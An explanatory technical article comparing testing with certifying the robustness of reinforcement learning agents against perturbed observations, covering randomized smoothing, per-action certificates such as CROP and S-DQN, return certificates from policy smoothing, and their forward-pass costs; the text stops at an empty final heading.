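# The computational cost of certifying the robustness of reinforcement learning agents, compared with testing them

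## What is being compared: a test and a certificate

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has been used to control robots and to play Go and video games. The resulting agents are often fragile, and an attacker who slightly alters the sensor readings can make a good agent perform very badly. Testing an agent means running it, with or without an attacker, and recording its score. Certifying it means proving that no attacker of a given strength can push the score below some level. This proved limit is called a robustness certificate, and it usually takes far more computation than a test.

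### The agent and its score

CartPole, a small standard task, can make the comparison precise. A cart runs along a track with an upright pole hinged to it, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The rules are given in *Cart Pole*, a reference page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks. At each step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps in the older version of the task and 500 in the newer.

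An episode is one run, and H is its length in steps. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a perfect agent scores 200 in the older version. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Here it is a neural network, and a forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one input. A 200-step episode therefore requires 200 forward passes, plus the computation to simulate the cart. Most comparisons of the computation needed for testing and certifying are based on the number of forward passes.

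Returns vary from episode to episode because each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so people normally average over many episodes.

### What the attacker may change

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, the possibly incomplete description that the agent receives. The attacks relevant here change the observation but not the state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker that gives the agent a false reading ν(s) in place of the true state s. The agent chooses its action from the false reading, but the action takes effect in the true state. The paper's example is a car with a wrong GPS position, which plans its route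 from the wrong place and may hit a wall.

In CartPole, for example, the sample starting observation in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* has the pole leaning about 0.023 radians to the right, a little over one degree. An attacker who subtracts 0.043 from that angle makes the pole appear to lean left. The policy may then push left, when it should have pushed right to bring the cart back under the pole. The real pole tips further, and the next decision starts from a worse position. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding over an episode as the difference from attacks on ordinary classifiers, where each input is independent.

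The name "robust reinforcement learning" also covers a separate literature on changes to the environment itself, such as a pole that is heavier than it was in training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two. A certificate against false observations does not guarantee that the agent can handle a heavier pole.

An attacker who could report anything at all would make the question trivial, so every analysis sets a perturbation budget. The usual measure of size is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector: square the changes, add them up, take the square root. What differs is the period that the budget covers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, a certification framework for agents that choose among a few actions, allow the attacker a change of length ε at every single step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021),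 in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix one total B for the whole episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_H‖²) ≤ B,

where ε_t is the change at step t. The attacker can spend this total as it likes, and can decide as the episode unfolds, after seeing what the agent has done so far. In the video game Pong, for instance, it pays to save the budget for the moments when the ball nears the paddle. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep the episode-wide form and extend it to other measures of length.

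Per-step and total budgets convert only roughly, so two certificates with the same number can cover very different attackers. Changes of length 0.05 at each of 200 steps have a total length of 0.05 × √200, or about 0.71. A guarantee against a total of 0.71 therefore covers that per-step attacker, but it also covers one who makes a single change of length 0.71. That is a very large change in CartPole, where the pole counts as fallen at 0.21 radians.

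### Three evaluations on one number line

A standard test runs the agent without an attacker for some number of episodes and averages the return. This estimates ordinary performance, which can be a poor guide to performance under attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a toy world with three states, where the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing once an attacker swaps the observations. A policy that acts at random loses nothing, because it ignores its observations. A standard test would rank the first policy higher, even though the second does better under attack.

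An attack test runs the agent while a particular algorithm perturbs its observations. The one that Kumar and colleagues built looks, at each step, for a small change that would make the agent pick a much worse action, judged by the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. If no sufficiently harmful change is within reach, it saves its budget. The result is an upper bound on worst-case performance: the strongest attacker within the budget does at least as much damage as the one in the test. (Since the figure is an average over sampled episodes, it carries some sampling error too.)

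The figure lies closer to the worst case when the attack is stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier attacks, which relied on value estimates from the agent's training, could be weaker than they looked, and developed two stronger attacks that don't use those estimates. Attackers that were themselves trained by reinforcement learning followed a year later. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about classifiers, whose accuracy under the best available attack depends on which attacks exist at the time of the test.

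A certificate comes at the worst case from the other side. In the form Kumar and colleagues use, it is a number R̲ for which one can prove

min E[return] ≥ R̲,

where the minimum runs over every attacker within the budget B, including those nobody has invented yet. This is a return certificate. A per-action certificate instead guarantees that the chosen action at one step stays the same under any small enough perturbation. For either kind, the largest budget for which the proof goes through is the certified radius.

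With invented figures for one agent in the 200-step CartPole task and one fixed budget, the order is this (not to scale):

```
0 -------- 120 ------------ 150 -------------- 175 ----------- 198 --- 200
       certificate    true worst case      attack test    standard test
```

The true worst case (150 here) is unknown, because computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. Mangal and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete even for a single input to a classifier. In practice, this means that the known methods become far too slow as networks grow. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound of 175, and a tighter proof can raise the lower bound of 120. If the two bounds meet, they give the exact worst case.

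When Wu and colleagues attacked agents they had certified, the measured returns never fell below the certified bounds, as valid bounds require, and one of the bounds matched the measured return over a wide range of attack budgets. They also found agents that did equally well under attack but had very different certificates. Kumar and colleagues found that their certified agents did much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. A low certificate is therefore weak evidence of a bad agent, because failing to prove robustness does not show that a successful attack exists.

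A per-action certificate also doesn't show that the action is good. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress that a classifier's certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of output, whether or not the output was right. A CartPole policy that always pushes left would have an unlimited certified radius at every step, but would drop the pole almost at once. A return certificate avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the score itself.

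### How noise yields a guarantee

Many of these certificates rest on randomized smoothing, which began with image classifiers. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It turns any classifier f, such as one that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify a photograph x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, and applies f to each one. The output of g is the class that f returns most often.

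Suppose "cat" wins with a share p of the votes. An attacker now shifts the photograph by some δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but if δ is short compared with σ the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, among all those that give "cat" a share p at x, would lose the most votes after the shift. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the share falls to

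Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a fraction back into a position on the curve: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the expression stays above one half, which means as long as

‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The argument uses only f's vote share, p, so f can be a network of any size or design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

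Suppose σ is 0.5 and the true share for "cat" is 0.90. The radius is then 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A shift of length 0.3 can lower the share to 0.75 at worst, and a shift of length 0.64 can lower it to exactly one half. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of length 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to move a hundred of them by 25 levels out of 255.

The guarantee applies to g, the voter over noisy copies, but not to f on its own. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents finding routes through a shared space, reports that smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attacker to about 65%. The study therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover, and uses the certificate as a check on how smooth that policy is.

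### Why the vote share needs a confidence bound

The example assumed that we know p. In practice we estimate p from a sample of votes, and the estimate can be too high. Suppose we draw 100 noisy copies and the classifier labels all 100 "cat". If we use the observed share, 1, as p, then Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite and the formula certifies the photograph against every possible change, including replacing it with a picture of a dog.

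The remedy is to replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with high probability. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. With 100 votes out of 100 and a permitted error of α = 0.001, the bound is α^(1/100), about 0.933, and the radius falls from infinity to 1.5σ. With 900 votes out of 1,000 and the same α, the bound is about 0.867, so at σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. This reduction of 0.08 is due to the finite sample, and more forward passes would recover part of it.

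The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first uses 100 noisy copies only to guess the winning class. It then uses the votes from a separate batch of 100,000 to compute the confidence bound, because picking the winner and measuring its lead on the same votes would bias the measurement upward. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a class and a radius, and with α = 0.001 the chance of a false guarantee is at most one in a thousand. That risk comes from unlucky noise draws and does not grow with the attacker's skill.

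This repetition makes certification slow. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a smoothed prediction from 100 noisy copies. Agents are more complicated to certify because an episode is a long series of inputs, each of which depends on the actions before it. A policy that chooses among a few actions is a kind of classifier, so one can smooth its individual decisions. One can also add noise throughout whole episodes and work with the distribution of returns. Kumar and colleagues took the second approach for CartPole, using 10 episodes for each routine check during training, 1,000 for each attack test and 10,000 for the certificate.

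## The case for certifying each action

Certifying each action lets the operator of a running agent detect when its current decision may not be robust, which a guaranteed return cannot do because it describes whole episodes. Suppose the position sensor of a warehouse robot can be wrong by at most ε. As long as the certified radius at the current step is larger than ε, the robot does what it would have done with the true reading. When the radius drops below ε, the system can raise an alarm, slow the robot down or switch to a simpler controller.

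Certifying each action works even though the agent receives only the possibly false observation, because the guarantee covers every observation within the radius of the one received, including the true one. The calculation requires only the network and the current observation, not a simulator. It treats each step separately, so the guarantee holds however the attacker behaved earlier in the episode.

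### From action values to a radius

CROP computes such a radius for agents trained by Q-learning. In Q-learning, the network estimates how much reward the agent can still collect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. This estimate is the action's value, Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest value. One forward pass returns the values of all actions.

At each step, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues does the following:

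1. Make m copies of the observation, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and run the network on all of them.
2. Clip every value to a fixed range from V_min to V_max, then average over the copies. This gives a smoothed value Q̃(s, a) for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest smoothed value, a₁, and note the runner-up, a₂.
4. Compute an allowance for sampling error, Δ = (V_max − V_min) × √(ln(1/α) / 2m), where α is the permitted chance of error.
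5. If a₁ leads a₂ by at least 2Δ, certify the action with the radius

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂)],

where

u₁ = (Q̃(s, a₁) − Δ − V_min) / (V_max − V_min),
u₂ = (Q̃(s, a₂) + Δ − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m bounded numbers is likely to be from the true mean. The radius has nearly the same form as for the photograph of the cat, but with a factor of one half, because an attacker can lower the best action's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time, each by at most ‖δ‖/σ on the bell-curve scale.

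An agent cannot abstain in the middle of a game, so when the best-looking action's lead over the next best is too small to certify, CROP takes that action anyway and marks the step as uncertified.

Φ⁻¹ accepts only numbers between 0 and 1. Vote shares already lie in that range, but an action's value could be −40 or 300, so the algorithm has to rescale it. Rescaling requires the highest and lowest values that the network can produce over all possible inputs, and nobody knows these for a large network. Wu and colleagues estimate them by running the agent for a while and recording the values it produces.

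Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, show how much the certified radius depends on this estimate. In their example σ is 0.1, m is 100, α is 0.05, and the two best actions have average values of 3 and −3. With a range of −10 to 10 the certified radius is 0.007. With a range of −3.5 to 3.5 it is 0.086, about twelve times as large. Taking more samples helps much less than narrowing the range. By the same formula, 10,000 copies with the wide range would give a radius of 0.035, and no number of copies would give more than 0.039.

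CROP's guarantee holds even if the network's true range is wider than the recorded one, although they also warn that the radius could then be badly overestimated. The warning would be right if CROP averaged the raw values, but it clips each value first and chooses its action from the clipped averages, so the function it certifies stays within the recorded range. A poor estimate of the range can still make the radius smaller or the agent worse. If the range is too narrow, for example, the values of both actions hit the ceiling and the gap between them disappears. If the agent were deployed without the clipping, a poor estimate could also make the guarantee false.

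### Counting votes instead

One can avoid the range altogether by letting each noisy copy cast a vote. In S-DQN, the agent that Sun and colleagues built, a copy counts as one vote for whichever action the network values most in that copy. The average is then a vote share, as in the photograph example, and it goes straight into the formula:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(share of a₁ − Δ) − Φ⁻¹(share of a₂ + Δ)], with Δ = √(ln(1/α) / 2m).

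S-DQN uses only 100 copies per step. The allowance Δ is therefore 0.122, so even a unanimous vote counts as 0.878 against 0.122, and the radius cannot exceed 1.16σ. Sun and colleagues used a noise level σ of 0.1 in Pong and Freeway, which caps the radius at 0.116. Their best agent reached 0.104 in Pong and 0.113 in Freeway, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous at most steps, and the small sample kept the radius from being larger.

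CROP's averaging did much worse in the same comparison. Its best radius was 0.067, and the radius was zero for most combinations of agent and game. The allowance probably explains much of this. With 100 copies, the average values of the two best actions have to differ by 24% of the full range before CROP can certify anything, and a single action in a video game seldom matters that much. With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues used, a difference of 2.4% is enough, but Sun and colleagues consider that many copies impractical.

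The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because S-DQN also has a denoiser, an extra network trained to remove the noise before the observation reaches the Q-network. The denoiser makes the votes more consistent, but it also means every noisy copy has to pass through two networks.

### What the radius shows in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues computed the radius at each of 500 steps in two Atari games, for agents trained by six different methods. They scaled the pixel values from 0 to 1 and averaged over 10 episodes.

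In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the best training methods gave large radii. An agent trained with RadialRL, which minimises a worst-case loss over small perturbations, reached 1.6 at σ = 1. A radius of 1.6 covers an attacker who turns any two pixel values from black to white (a change of length 1.41), but not three (1.73). Agents trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4 and still played well. Agents with standard training had low radii at every noise level.

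Agents playing Pong were far more fragile, and most could only cope with noise of about 0.01 to 0.03. At σ = 0.03, with 10,000 copies, the formula cannot give a radius above about 0.07, which is less than a tenth of the change needed to turn one pixel value from black to white.

The radius in Pong also rose and fell in a regular cycle, once per point:

- While the ball flies towards the opponent at the start of a point, the radius is low.
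- After the opponent returns the ball, the radius climbs gradually as the agent moves into position.
- As the ball approaches the agent's paddle, the radius climbs quickly.
- Once the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen, the radius collapses.

A simple alarm that went off whenever the radius was low would go off after every point, because the radius is lowest when nothing the agent does makes much difference. With no ball on the screen, moving up and moving down have almost the same value, so a tiny change in the picture can switch the agent from one to the other without hurting it. The certificates are strongest, though, when the ball is near the paddle, which is when an attacker has the most to gain.

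A sensible alarm would therefore need a second number, such as the gap in value between the best action and the worst. CROP's radius already depends on the gap in value, since a small gap automatically gives a small radius. A voting radius does not, because an action that is only slightly better in every noisy copy still wins every vote. The operator could then look for steps where the vote is close and the gap in value is large. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested such an alarm, so the case for one rests only on the radii.

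### From single actions to a whole episode

Stable actions matter only because they help the agent get a good score. If ε is smaller than the radius at every step of an episode, the attacker cannot change any action, and the return is the same as without an attack. But the radius is usually smaller than ε at a few steps, and then one needs to know what happens after the agent takes a wrong action at those steps.

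CROP-LoRE, the tree search in the CROP framework, explores every trajectory the attacker might be able to cause. At each state, it computes a radius for every alternative action, defined as the smallest per-step budget at which the attacker might be able to force that action. For a given budget ε, the search follows the agent's preferred action and every alternative whose radius is at most ε, and it repeats this at each state it reaches until the episode ends. The lowest return among these trajectories is the certified bound.

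Here is a three-step example with two actions, invented returns and ε = 0.05:

```
start (radius 0.08)
 └─ right ─ A (radius 0.03)
             ├─ right ─ B (radius 0.06)
             │           └─ right ─ return 3
             └─ left ── C (radius 0.02)
                         ├─ left ── return 2
                         └─ right ─ return 1
```

The attacker can't change the first action, because its budget of 0.05 is less than 0.08. It can change the action at A, which opens the path through C, where it can change the action again. The certified return is therefore 1. For any budget below 0.03, the agent stays on the upper path and the certified return is 3.

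CROP-LoRE finds the whole series of bounds in one search. It starts with ε = 0 and keeps a queue of unopened branches, sorted by radius. It then raises ε to the next radius in the queue, opens that branch and updates the minimum. It can skip the values of ε in between because the bound cannot change there.

The method needs a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If the next state were partly random, an action could lead to many states, and trying it once wouldn't show what happens in the others. The Atari games qualify because a seed set at the start of the episode fixes all their randomness. The search also has to return to earlier states to try other actions, which simulators usually allow but physical robots don't. The bound holds only for one starting state. In CartPole, where the four numbers that describe the starting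 state are random, a new start would need a new search.

Two shortcuts keep the tree smaller. The first, pruning, abandons a path as soon as the reward collected so far reaches the lowest total already found, because that path can no longer lower the minimum. Pruning requires that no reward be negative, so Wu and colleagues changed the scoring to count a lost ball as zero instead of a negative score. The second shortcut, memorization, stores results for states the search has already visited. Wu and colleagues also suggest running an ordinary attack first, so that the search can use the low score it finds as a pruning threshold from the beginning.

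When the search finishes, it can give a very good bound, and this is the CROP bound that matched the measured return under attack. In Freeway, with 200-step episodes, the RadialRL agent had a certified return of 2 against an attacker who could make a change of length 1.2 at every step. In Pong, the bound rose above zero only for low noise and small budgets. A bound of zero needs no computation when there are no negative rewards, because the return cannot fall below zero.

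### Counting the forward passes

Certifying every action in one episode takes m × H forward passes. A tree takes m forward passes for each state at which the search has to compute the possible actions.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed agent, one episode | H | 500 steps: 500 |
| S-DQN, every action certified | m × H | 100 copies, 500 steps: 50,000 |
| CROP, every action certified | m × H | 10,000 copies, 500 steps: 5 million |
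| CROP-LoRE | m × states explored | 10,000 copies, full tree with 2 actions and 10 steps: 10.2 million |

The per-action methods take m times as much computation as an ordinary run. But a smoothed agent needs those m forward passes anyway to choose each action, and computing the radius from them takes only a little more arithmetic. For someone who has already decided to deploy a smoothed agent, the per-action certificates therefore add almost no computation. The copies are also independent, so a graphics processor can evaluate many at once.

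The tree is a different matter. If the attacker can force any of A actions at every step, the number of states to examine is

1 + A + A² + … + A^(H−1) = (A^H − 1) / (A − 1).

With two actions, the full tree has 1,023 states for 10 steps and about a million for 20. At 10,000 copies per state, the 20-step tree takes over 10 billion forward passes. With five actions, as in the simulated motorway that Wu and colleagues also used, a 10-step tree has 2.4 million states. A full tree for the 200-step CartPole task would have about 10⁶⁰ states.

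Real trees are much smaller when the agent is robust. If the attacker can switch between two actions at only 5 steps along each path, there are 32 trajectories. In a 200-step episode, that means at most 6,400 states, or 64 million forward passes. With 20 such steps, there are about a million trajectories. The amount of computation therefore depends on the agent as much as on the task, and Wu and colleagues report searches that took from a few hours to five days. For CartPole and the motorway, where the agent earns reward at almost every step, they cut the episodes to 10 steps. They name the exponential worst case as the main limitation and advise against using the method for long episodes or large action sets.

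The risk of a false guarantee also grows with the number of states. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error (α) at each state. They put the confidence in the whole tree at (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of explored states at which the attacker could interfere. With 20 such states, the confidence is about 36%. They argue that N is usually small because real attackers can interfere at only a few steps, but their threat model lets the attacker alter every observation. Li and colleagues describe these bounds as deterministic, although the bounds are probabilistic.

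To be 95% sure that all the certificates in a 500-step episode are correct, one can lower α from 0.05 to 0.0001. Keeping the allowance Δ the same size then takes only about three times as many copies, because Δ depends on α only through the logarithm of 1/α.

### Several agents sharing one task

When several agents work together, one wrong action can spoil the result for all of them. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* describes robots on a small grid where a false reading sends one robot into another's path and blocks the whole team. With four agents, an unprotected policy succeeded 95.8% of the time without an attacker and 2.5% of the time under the strongest attack.

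*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extends the voting method to such teams. The method adds noise to all the agents' observations at once, runs the whole team on each noisy copy, and counts the votes separately for each agent. If each of N agents evaluates a network on its own observation, an episode takes m × N × H forward passes. Each agent gets its own radius, and the team's radius is the smallest of these.

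The number of statistical tests also rises to N × H. Four agents over 100 steps need 400 tests, which at α = 0.01 allows about four false certificates. Dividing α by the number of agents would correct for this within each step, but it makes certificates harder to obtain. Mu and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. They first multiply each agent's p-value by the agent's importance. The p-value is the chance of a vote at least this one-sided if the action had no true majority, and the importance is an estimate of how much the team would lose if that agent acted differently. The team's radius covers only the agents that pass the test.

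Scaling each agent's p-value by its importance keeps one unimportant agent from reducing the whole team's radius, but it weakens the guarantee. An importance below 1 shrinks the p-value, so an unimportant agent passes more easily, and the scaled p-value no longer limits the chance of a mistake about that agent.

For the team's return, Mu and colleagues use a tree search like CROP-LoRE. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions at every step, so the tree could branch much more than it does for a single agent. To limit this, they branch only for agents that fail the test, and then only between the two actions with the most votes, so four uncertain agents give 16 branches. They also tried voting with a single agent in Freeway and obtained tighter bounds than CROP-LoRE, partly because they left out actions that had received no votes. Leaving out those actions is safe only for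 budgets that are small compared with the noise, since a larger change can give votes to an action that had none.

In Checkers, a two-agent game, the guaranteed team return equalled the return under attack at every noise level tested. In Switch, a four-agent game, one team had a guaranteed return of 14 at the highest noise level and scored 14.4 under attack. Another Switch team had negative returns, which ruled out pruning, so the search had to follow every trajectory to its end.

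The training method also affected the radii. In Checkers, agents trained with a method that adds up their individual value estimates had very unequal radii, and the less robust agent determines the radius for both. Mu and colleagues suspect that one agent learns a useful strategy and the other then learns a lazier one.

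## The case for certifying the total reward of an episode

An agent can still do well after taking some wrong actions, such as moving the Pong paddle the wrong way while the ball is far off. A return certificate allows for this because it concerns only the final score, so nobody needs a tree search to find out which wrong actions matter.

The deployed agent also needs only one noisy forward pass per step, compared with 100 for S-DQN. Certifying the return takes many episodes, but it only has to be done once. If all episodes are the same length, 10,000 certification episodes take about as many forward passes as the extra 99 per step that S-DQN uses over 101 episodes of play.

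A return certificate can also cover environments with random transitions, where CROP's tree search cannot be used, and continuous actions such as a steering angle. A guarantee that the action stays exactly the same would be useless for steering, because a tiny change in the observation nearly always changes the angle slightly.

### Why the classifier proof fails

Policy smoothing, a method from Kumar and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it, during training, certification and deployment.

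Suppose a noisy CartPole agent scores at least 150 in a share p of its episodes when there is no attacker. We want to know how low an attacker can push that share. This problem resembles the one with the cat photograph. If we join all the observations of an episode into one long list of numbers, the attacker may shift that list by a total length of at most B, and the event "scores at least 150" takes the place of the label "cat".

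An attacker of an agent can watch what happens and adapt, while the photograph's attacker has to choose the shift before the noise is drawn. Suppose the agent moves right when its first noisy reading is high and left when it is low. The attacker learns something about the first noise value from the move, and can then push the second reading up after a move to the right and down after a move to the left. This splits the cloud of noisy readings, with one part moving up and the other down. The proof by Cohen and colleagues compares two round clouds of the same shape, so it no longer applies.

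### Why the attacker might as well spend everything at once

Kumar and colleagues proved that the same formula holds anyway. They started from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. Among all events that have probability p under one distribution, it identifies the one that is least likely under another. Their adaptive version simplifies the attacker step by step:

1. Replace an attacker who acts at random with one who follows a fixed rule. The random attacker's result is an average over fixed rules, and at least one of them does as much damage as the average.
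2. Let the attacker use up any leftover budget at the last step. In the worst case, this can only increase the damage.
3. Consider the last two steps at which the attacker changes anything. Given everything that happened before, the remaining attack is an ordinary shift of a round Gaussian cloud. The worst-case damage depends on the length of the shift and not on its direction, so the attacker could spend the same budget on a single number at the earlier of the two steps.
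4. Repeat this, moving backwards through the episode, until the whole budget B falls on the first number of the first observation.

What the attacker learns along the way doesn't help in the worst case, because it can change the direction of later perturbations but cannot increase their total length. The result is

share under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

If p is 0.90, then at worst a budget of σ/2 lowers the share to 0.78 and a budget of σ lowers it to 0.61. The formula does not include the number of steps or pixels.

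Putting the whole attack into the first observation is the worst case only because the formula has to cover every possible game, including very artificial ones. It would be a poor way to attack a real game of Pong. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the agent earns the reward if the first number it reads, including noise, is below a cutoff. An attacker who adds B to that number lowers the share of games in which the agent earns the reward to exactly the value in the formula. So nobody can improve the formula without using more information about the game or the agent.

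### From one share to the average return

Most games have more than two possible scores. To bound the average, Kumar and colleagues used a technique from an earlier paper on classifiers, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. If the possible returns are r₀ < r₁ < … < r_n, the average return is

r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) × P(return ≥ r₁) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) × P(return ≥ r_n).

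One can apply the formula to each probability separately and add up the results. Here is an invented agent that scores between 0 and 3, with a budget of B = 0.5σ:

| Score | Share of episodes without an attacker | Guaranteed share under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| At least 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| At least 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Average score | 2.39 | 2.06 |

Using the whole distribution of scores gives a better bound than using the average alone. An average of 2.39, with scores between 0 and 3, would guarantee no more than 1.89, because the bound would also have to hold for an agent that scores only 0 or 3. The agent in the table rarely scores 0.

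The complete procedure is:

1. Train the agent with noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Run m episodes with fresh noise at every step, without an attacker, and record the returns.
3. For each threshold, count the share of episodes that reach it, and replace the share with a lower confidence bound.
4. Put each bound through Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).
5. Multiply by the gaps between thresholds and add up.

Only step 2 uses the neural network, so one batch of episodes is enough to certify every budget B.

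The choice of method for step 3 can make a large difference to the guarantee. One method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all thresholds at once by subtracting √(ln(2/α)/2m) from every share, or 0.014 for 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Another computes a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each of CartPole's 200 thresholds, with the permitted error divided by 200. For an agent that scored 200 in all 10,000 episodes, the first method guarantees an average of about 177 against a budget equal to σ, and the second guarantees about 197. Kumar and colleagues used the second method for CartPole and found only a slight improvement, but its advantage is greatest for agents that almost never fail.

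### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues certified agents in four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate at 95% confidence:

| Task | Steps per episode | Forward passes for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, a single point | about 100 | about 1 million |
| CartPole | up to 200 | up to 2 million |
| Freeway | 250 | 2.5 million |
| Mountain Car | up to 999 | up to 10 million |

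In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and the action is a continuous acceleration. In the Atari games, some of the agent's actions were repeated at random. Without this, an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore its observations, so it would be perfectly robust to changes in them but uninteresting to study.

In CartPole and single-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average against the worst possible attacker was higher than an ordinary agent's measured average against one particular attacker. Kumar and colleagues don't claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

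On a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points, the method's certificate was too low to show any advantage over the ordinary agent. The formula covers a worst case in which one early perturbation ruins the whole game, but in real Pong each point starts almost afresh. An attacker who wants to spoil 25 points equally therefore has only a fifth of the total budget for each point, a limit the formula can't take into account. The fraction is a fifth because the squares of the per-point budgets add up to the square of the total.

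The guarantee also applies only to the average over episodes, so a single episode can still go badly. It assumes the deployed agent faces the same environment as in certification, and few people could run a physical robot for 10,000 episodes to check this.

### The price of a per-step budget

Wu and colleagues also bound the return from noisy episodes, using an algorithm called CROP-GRE. Their per-step budget of ε allows a total of up to ε√H over an episode of H steps, and both of their bounds depend on this total.

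The expectation bound limits how fast the average return can fall:

average under attack ≥ average without attack − (J_max − J_min) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. For the invented agent above, with a total budget of 0.5σ, this guarantees 1.19, compared with 2.06 from the sum over thresholds. Wu and colleagues themselves consider the expectation bound too loose for practical use. Their constant is twice as large as it needs to be, because the proof allows for returns as far from zero as the full range, when measuring from the midpoint would halve the distance. Correcting this would raise the guarantee to 1.79.

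The percentile bound is much better. It guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the noisy returns without an attacker, where

p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ).

(For a percentile p other than the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is added inside the brackets.) With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the bound gets worse quickly as episodes get longer:

| Steps (H) | Total budget (ε√H) | Percentile that bounds the median |
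|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 24th |
| 200 | 1.41 | 7.9th |
| 500 | 2.24 | 1.3rd |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.08th |

At 500 steps, the length Wu and colleagues used for Atari games, the method guarantees only that the median return under attack is at least about the 1.3rd percentile of the noisy agent's returns without an attack. If it plays badly in 2% of episodes, the certified score is bad even if the agent plays perfectly in the rest. With 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the method can't certify anything once ε√H exceeds about 3.4σ, because even the lowest sampled return is no longer a reliable lower bound on the percentile it needs.

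A change of 0.1 is also much smaller than 1.6, the per-action radius of the best Freeway agent at the same noise level. The two certificates apply to different smoothed agents, but certifying actions looks far more promising in this game against an attacker who can interfere at every step.

No proof can remove the factor √H for games in general. For example, a ship might estimate its position by adding up 500 noisy speed readings, and run aground if the estimate is too far off. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with √H, but an attacker who adds ε to every reading creates an error that grows with H. Relative to the noise, the attack therefore grows with √H, as in the formula. A proof could do better only by using some fact about the particular game, such as the near-independence of points in Pong.

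Wu and colleagues warn that CROP-GRE doesn't work against an adaptive attacker, because their proof fixes the noise in advance. Kumar and colleagues' theorem removes this limitation. An attacker who changes each observation by at most ε never exceeds a total of ε√H, however it adapts, so the percentile bound still holds with the same numbers. Sun and colleagues use the same percentile formula with a total budget B in place of ε√H. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which presents a method for training agents with larger certified radii, also uses a total budget. Li and colleagues instead bound an exponential function of the return, which gives bad episodes extra weight.

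### Searching for the worst case numerically

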